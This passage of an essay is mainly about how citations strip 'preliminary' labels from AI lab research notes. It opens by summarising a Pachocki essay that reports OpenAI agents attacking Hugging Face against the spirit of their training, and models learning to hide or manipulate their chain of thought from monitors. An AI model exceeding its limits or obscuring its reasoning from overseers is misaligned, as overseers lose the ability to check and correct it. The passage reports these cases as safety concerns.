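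Pachocki worries most about generalisation, or how a model behaves in situations unlike those in its training. Developers can reward good behaviour during training, but how well this works depends on the range of situations the training covers. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, they followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had learned. Developers can instead draw on the good behaviour in the text a model first learned from, but with enough further training towards difficult goals, a model can learn to bend its principles to reach them.

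Since no good theory of generalisation exists, he thinks that checking a model's behaviour is arguably more important than the training methods. OpenAI's main bet has been to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Pachocki reports that the company's evaluations show this is becoming less reliable, for three reasons:

- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers have to supervise, and supervision may teach a model to hide things.
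- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Models can do more without writing out their reasoning at all.

He calls for companies' voluntary safety policies to become widely mandated standards for continued development, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. He thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI, but he rejects racing ahead at all costs. In his view, no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common and wants governments to make international coordination a top priority.

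"Informal" is an odd label for this essay, a senior executive's considered argument about what governments and companies should do. Nothing in it suggests that he means to revise it. The label would better suit some of the evidence, since Pachocki gives no figures for the decline in monitoring and bases his forecast of recursive self-improvement on unspecified "internal results". The essay appears on the main website under "Safety" and "Research", without the word "informal".

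The main difficulty in quoting Pachocki's essay was deciding whether an opinion was his or OpenAI's. He switches between "I" and "OpenAI", sometimes within a sentence, and uses "I" when he writes of a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement". A day later, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) reported that "the company strongly expects" the current pace to lead to recursive self-improvement, which attributes Pachocki's view to the company and drops the "could". Kumari also writes that the expectation is based on the growing use of AI in AI research, which is not the reason Pachocki gave.

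Two other writers kept the attribution. Willison (2026) quoted the passage about defence and credited it to Pachocki by name and title. In *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, Mowshowitz presented the essay as Pachocki's full position and warned readers that the summary was in Mowshowitz's own words. The summary keeps the phrase "based on internal results", so readers can at least see that they can't check the forecast. But it says that Pachocki expects recursive self-improvement "in a few years". This is a little firmer than the essay, which predicts that systems in the next few years are likely to increasingly drive their own development.

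## Why a status label gets lost in citation, and whether it matters

A reference entry lists authors, a title, a date and a venue, but has no standard place for a warning that the authors aren't sure yet. A warning in the title appears in every full citation. If the warning is in an opening note, as with the crosscoder research by Lindsey and colleagues, only people who visit the page will see it.

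### What fits in a reference entry

Most machine-learning authors write their references in BibTeX, a format from the 1980s in which the author picks a document type and fills in its fields. The type "article" requires an author, title, year and journal. Someone who files a web page as an article has to put something in the journal field, and the website's name is the obvious choice.

In *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, a write-up from the interpretability company Goodfire, the reference for *Towards Monosemanticity* ends with "2023. Transformer Circuits Thread", where readers would expect a journal. This does little harm because *Towards Monosemanticity* is a long, finished article. But Anthropic also publishes preliminary notes on that site, and a reference in this form would make a note indistinguishable from a full paper.

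The labs could prevent this, since they often supply the citation text that others copy. BibTeX's "technical report" type has an optional field for the kind of report, and the BibTeX manual gives "Research Note" as its example. But the entries that Anthropic supplies for its feature-steering study and OpenAI supplies for its latent-attribution post don't use this field or otherwise indicate that the work may be early.

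The citation entry a lab supplies will probably spread unchanged. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers about how they handle references and received 94 valid responses. Among the authors surveyed, 41.5% admitted to pasting BibTeX entries without checking them, and 76.7% of the reviewers said they don't inspect references thoroughly. The survey is small, but respondents had little reason to admit to these habits if they didn't have them.

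Xu and colleagues also built a tool that looks up each cited title in databases and on the web. In 56,381 papers on AI and computer security, they found 739 definitely invalid references, spread over about 1% of the papers. A tool like this is good at catching invented sources, but it can't detect lost labels, because the crosscoder note and the others are real sources.

Qualifying a source also makes the citing sentence longer. Mohsin and Rahman needed ten words to explain that sleeper agents are models that researchers trained to misbehave. Doing the same for twenty sources would add two hundred words to a section that most conferences' page limits already keep short. Authors also often cite several sources with one verb. When Korznikov and colleagues cite the DeepMind post together with a peer-reviewed benchmark, they would have to split the sentence to be tentative about one and confident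 about the other.

### From conjecture to fact

Sociologists described the loss of qualifiers long before labs had research blogs. In *Laboratory Life* (1979), Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar drew on Latour's two years of observing a Californian laboratory that studied hormones from the brain. They sorted scientists' statements into five types by how much qualification surrounds the claim. For the imaginary probe that detects sarcasm, the types would look roughly like this:

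1. A conjecture: "Models may represent sarcasm along a single direction."
2. A claim that draws attention to its evidence: "Results on three hundred sentences suggest that a linear probe can detect sarcasm."
3. A claim with a source attached: "One lab has reported that linear probes detect sarcasm."
4. A plain claim: "Linear probes detect sarcasm."
5. An assumption nobody states. A researcher uses the probe to count sarcastic replies and doesn't discuss whether it works.

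Latour and Woolgar called the qualifying words *modalities*. A claim becomes a fact as other scientists repeat it with fewer of these words, and it can become doubtful again if someone shows that the effect came from the apparatus. In their main example, researchers spent years arguing over the structure of a substance that makes the pituitary gland release a hormone. After they settled it in 1969, other laboratories could simply use the substance as a tool.

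On this account, dropping qualifiers is a normal and often useful part of science. Researchers who use a thermometer, for example, don't need to hedge about temperature. But it matters whether new evidence arrived between the hedged version and the plain one. Latour and Woolgar largely set that question aside because they were studying how scientists come to agree, not whether they should. In the crosscoder case, the new evidence went against the hedged claim, yet some researchers kept using decoder length as a measuring tool, which is close to treating the claim as the fifth type of statement.

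In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), Greenberg, a neurologist, examined the belief that muscle fibres in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce beta amyloid and are injured by it. Beta amyloid is the protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. He searched 766 papers, found 242 that discussed the claim, and collected every statement about it, along with the 675 citations attached to those statements. He marked each citation as supportive, neutral or critical, and noted which papers contained their own data. A colleague rechecked 17% of the papers, including all those with data.

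Only ten of the papers he compared had data that bore directly on the claim. Four supported it, all from one laboratory, and two of those probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it, including some from the same laboratory. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data. Later authors mostly ignored the six critical papers, though nobody had rebutted them.

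Meanwhile, support seemed to grow. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations rose sevenfold, to 636, but *citation paths*, the chains of citations leading from one paper to another, rose 777-fold, to 220,553. Paths multiply because each new paper extends the chains of every paper it cites. If three reviews each cite the same four experiments, a new paper that cites all three reviews creates twelve new paths to those experiments without adding any data. In Greenberg's network, 63% of all paths ran through a single review article.

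Two of Greenberg's findings resemble the problem with lab updates. The first concerns the narrower claim that amyloid builds up before other damage appears, for which he found 37 supporting citations. One paper stated the claim as fact and cited a paper that had only suggested that the deposits "may represent early changes". Nine of the 37 citations led to papers that contained nothing about the order of events. Greenberg calls the change from hypothesis to fact *citation transmutation*, and an author who writes "has been shown" about a preliminary note makes the same change.

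He also found seven papers that cited conference abstracts as if they were full papers, 17 times in all. A conference abstract briefly reports work not yet published in full, so it resembles a research update. In one case the correct reference was to pages A333–4 of a supplement, but the citing authors gave pages 333–334 of the journal. The status label was the letter "A" and the word "suppl", and without them the abstract looked like an article.

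Greenberg chose a single claim and had no comparison group, so his study shows that citation alone can build a belief but not how often it does. Others have since found something similar elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a network built from 51 studies of lung surgery that mostly cited one another and only twice cited a paper that questioned the operation. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* applies the method to much larger networks, of 764 documents on food and 2,926 on water, and counts how many citation chains end in a document that gives no source or doesn't make the claim.

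Machine learning shares these conditions in some ways. A few people wrote many of the works on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), as one group did on amyloid in muscle. But outsiders can repeat an experiment on an open model in weeks, and a critical test of crosscoders appeared within six months. Critical results have also spread better in machine learning. Greenberg suggests that negative findings spread poorly because they offer nothing exciting to repeat. The DeepMind post offered the news that a well-known team was changing its plans, and people cited it widely. Anthropic's study of feature steering also reported negative results, but it included no such news.

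### How often citations misreport their sources

The best figures on citation accuracy come from medicine. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that compared about 32,000 citing statements with their sources. They estimate that 16.9% of the statements were wrong in some way and 8.0% were seriously wrong, which usually means the source didn't support the claim at all. The rate hasn't improved since the 1980s.

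I would not apply 16.9% to lab updates. Individual studies varied so much that a new one could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. The raters also judged errors by whether the source supports the claim, so a sentence that gives the correct score for a probe but leaves out "in an early experiment" would probably pass. Labels could therefore be lost far more often than errors occur, as seems to happen in the small samples here, without contradicting the medical figures.

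In a larger study across many fields, *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025) used software to compare about 13 million citing sentences with the papers they cite. The software scored each sentence's similarity to every result or conclusion in the cited paper, from 1 (different claims) to 5 (identical claims), and kept the highest score. The researchers then tested whether authors lose information by relying on each other's summaries. They matched about 50,000 pairs of papers that cite the same claim, where one paper in each pair also cites an intermediary that had already described that claim. The papers that cited an intermediary scored 0.06 lower.

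That is a tiny difference on a five-point scale, and citing an intermediary doesn't prove that anyone copied from it. The method also compares only results and conclusions, so it can't detect the loss of a label that appears in an opening note. It probably measures drift in content well enough, but it is little use for measuring lost caution.

Other research suggests that authors often cite sources they haven't opened. Chen and colleagues mention an estimate, based on the spread of misprints in physics, that authors copied 70–90% of citations from other papers' reference lists. That estimate depends on a model and predates today's easy access to papers. Chen and colleagues' starkest example is a short letter from 1980 about addiction among hospital patients who received opioids. By 2017 more than 600 works had cited it, and fewer than 20% of them mentioned that the patients were in hospital.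 Doctors took the letter as evidence that the drugs were safe to prescribe more widely. As with the sleeper agents, the missing detail was which population the researchers had studied.

### The dispute over publishing outside papers

Critics of AI safety research see lost labels as a symptom of a wider problem in the field. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and co-authors, describes a community that develops and spreads its ideas through research papers, but also through web forums and career advice, forecasting, and prize competitions. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, argues that the field escaped academia's delays but also gave up its safeguards, so ideas don't get the scrutiny they deserve. Transformer discloses that its main funder also pays for much of the research it criticises.

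The criticism depends on peer review catching mistakes that authors miss, which it sometimes would. For example, OpenAI's post on latent attribution doesn't compare its latents with a direction found without an SAE, and a missing baseline is one of the most common complaints from reviewers. But Transformer also reports that reviewing in computer science can be exceptionally bad, with overworked academics handing reviews to ChatGPT, and 74.5% of respondents to Xu and colleagues' survey thought peer review ineffective at catching citation errors.

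Reviewing the update also wouldn't stop later authors from dropping its status label. The peer-reviewed *SAEBench* dropped the label when it cited one of Anthropic's notes. Reviewers of a citing paper would notice only if they opened the source, and most don't.

Critics must also show that nothing else serves the purpose of peer review. Defenders point to open comments, which have sometimes served it well. Readers of the sleeper-agent note asked for a comparison that the team then ran, and Sam Marks's objection to the DeepMind experiment was as probing as most formal reviews. But nobody assigns commenters, who choose the posts that interest them, so a post may have no comments because readers found it sound or because nobody read it. The pool of commenters is also narrow. According to Transformer, researchers join the Alignment Forum by earning the trust of existing members, and working on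 alignment professionally isn't enough.

The strongest argument for interim updates is that they release work that would otherwise stay private, which is clearly true of some items. In Anthropic's April 2024 issue, Chris Olah and three colleagues proposed training SAEs so that, on any token, only a few latents are active and only a few influence the model's output. They tried this briefly on a one-layer model and found the latents about as good as the usual ones. They considered the result inconclusive and suggested that someone else might take up the idea, since they might not return to it for months. Work this preliminary would probably not have become a paper, and few outsiders would have heard of it without the update.

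For negative results, the argument holds only to the extent that labs choose to release them. Anthropic and DeepMind have both released some, but OpenAI has made no commitment to do so. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff there reviewed papers and blog posts, mostly for how they would look, and that this discouraged people from starting some projects. This is one anonymous account, and it may describe a time before the alignment blog existed. If it is still accurate, posts that skip outside review are still screened for their effect on the company's image.

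Speed is the other common defence. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. That is a good reason to publish before review, but preprints also come out before review. When the AI researcher David Krueger asked people in the field why they didn't publish in traditional venues, they gave three other reasons, none of them about whether the work was ready: everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy.

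### Whether specialists need the label

The first of those reasons also supports the claim that lost labels do no harm. If the readers are specialists, they already know that the crosscoder note was preliminary and can supply the caveat themselves.

Some evidence supports this. Chen and colleagues found that authors cite work from their own field more faithfully than work from other fields, and their own work most faithfully of all. Specialists also understood the DeepMind post well enough to argue about what it tested. And *Open source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder paper* calls the work a "paper" in its title but describes Anthropic's evidence as "preliminary" in the text, so the writers evidently knew the status of what they were replicating.

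But specialists wrote nearly all the papers in Greenberg's network, many of them in one narrow subject, and the belief spread anyway. He thinks many may not have known about the critical data, because no review article mentioned them. Readers can know that a source is preliminary without knowing what has happened since. The researchers who kept using decoder lengths were specialists too, and they needed the later test.

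The assumption that readers already know the context of these updates is also getting weaker. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, the training programme whose trainees replicated the crosscoder work, have risen about twentyfold in three years. People who enter the field in 2026 find the 2024 notes through citations, having missed the discussion. The newsletter that misreported DeepMind's plans went to a general audience.

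AI tools now do some of the reading. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 87.2% of researchers used them in their work. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of AI search engines, warns that an answer can cite a real source for a claim it contains, yet leave out "a critical qualifier". Earlier tests would miss this because they checked only whether the source supported the answer, so the study scores each citation on a five-level scale. A tool that scored citations this way could also check papers, if it read the opening note along with the results.

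### Remedies already in use

Authors and labs already have several ways to keep readers informed, and they solve different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | Reaches readers who never open the source? | Can reflect later evidence? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged title | Yes, if the citing author copies all of it | No | Anthropic's "pilot" and "toy" titles |
| Numbered versions | Only if the entry gives the version | Yes, if the authors revise the text | Preprint servers |
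| Correction note | No | Yes, for errors the authors accept | The January 2025 SAE recipe |
| Link to follow-up work | No | Yes | Anthropic's notes on ghost grads |
| "But see" in the citing sentence | Yes | Yes, up to the date of writing | A forum post on activation differences |

A hedged title is the easiest way to preserve a paper's status label, and the only one that keeps it in the bibliography without further effort from anyone. The hedge works best at the start of the title, because an author who shortens a title usually cuts the end. But a title can't change after people have cited it, so "early results" will still be there after ten replications. Authors also have a reason to avoid hedging, since a confident title attracts more readers.

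A preprint server keeps each version of a paper with its date, so a reader can check what a citing author could have read at the time. That is hard to do for the first issue of Circuits Updates or for OpenAI's opening post, because neither has numbered versions.

Correction notes work well for slips like the one in Anthropic's January 2025 recipe, because anyone who opens the page to copy the recipe will see the note. They work less well for mistaken conclusions, because the authors have to agree that they were wrong before they add a note.

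A link to later work doesn't require that agreement and would help most on the crosscoder page. But the lab has to maintain such links by hand, and it has more reason to link to its own improvements than to an outsider's criticism. Forum posts have an advantage because any reader can add the link in a comment.

The citing author can do the same with "but see", which takes less space than a full caveat. The author has to know that the later work exists, which is much more likely if the original page links to it.
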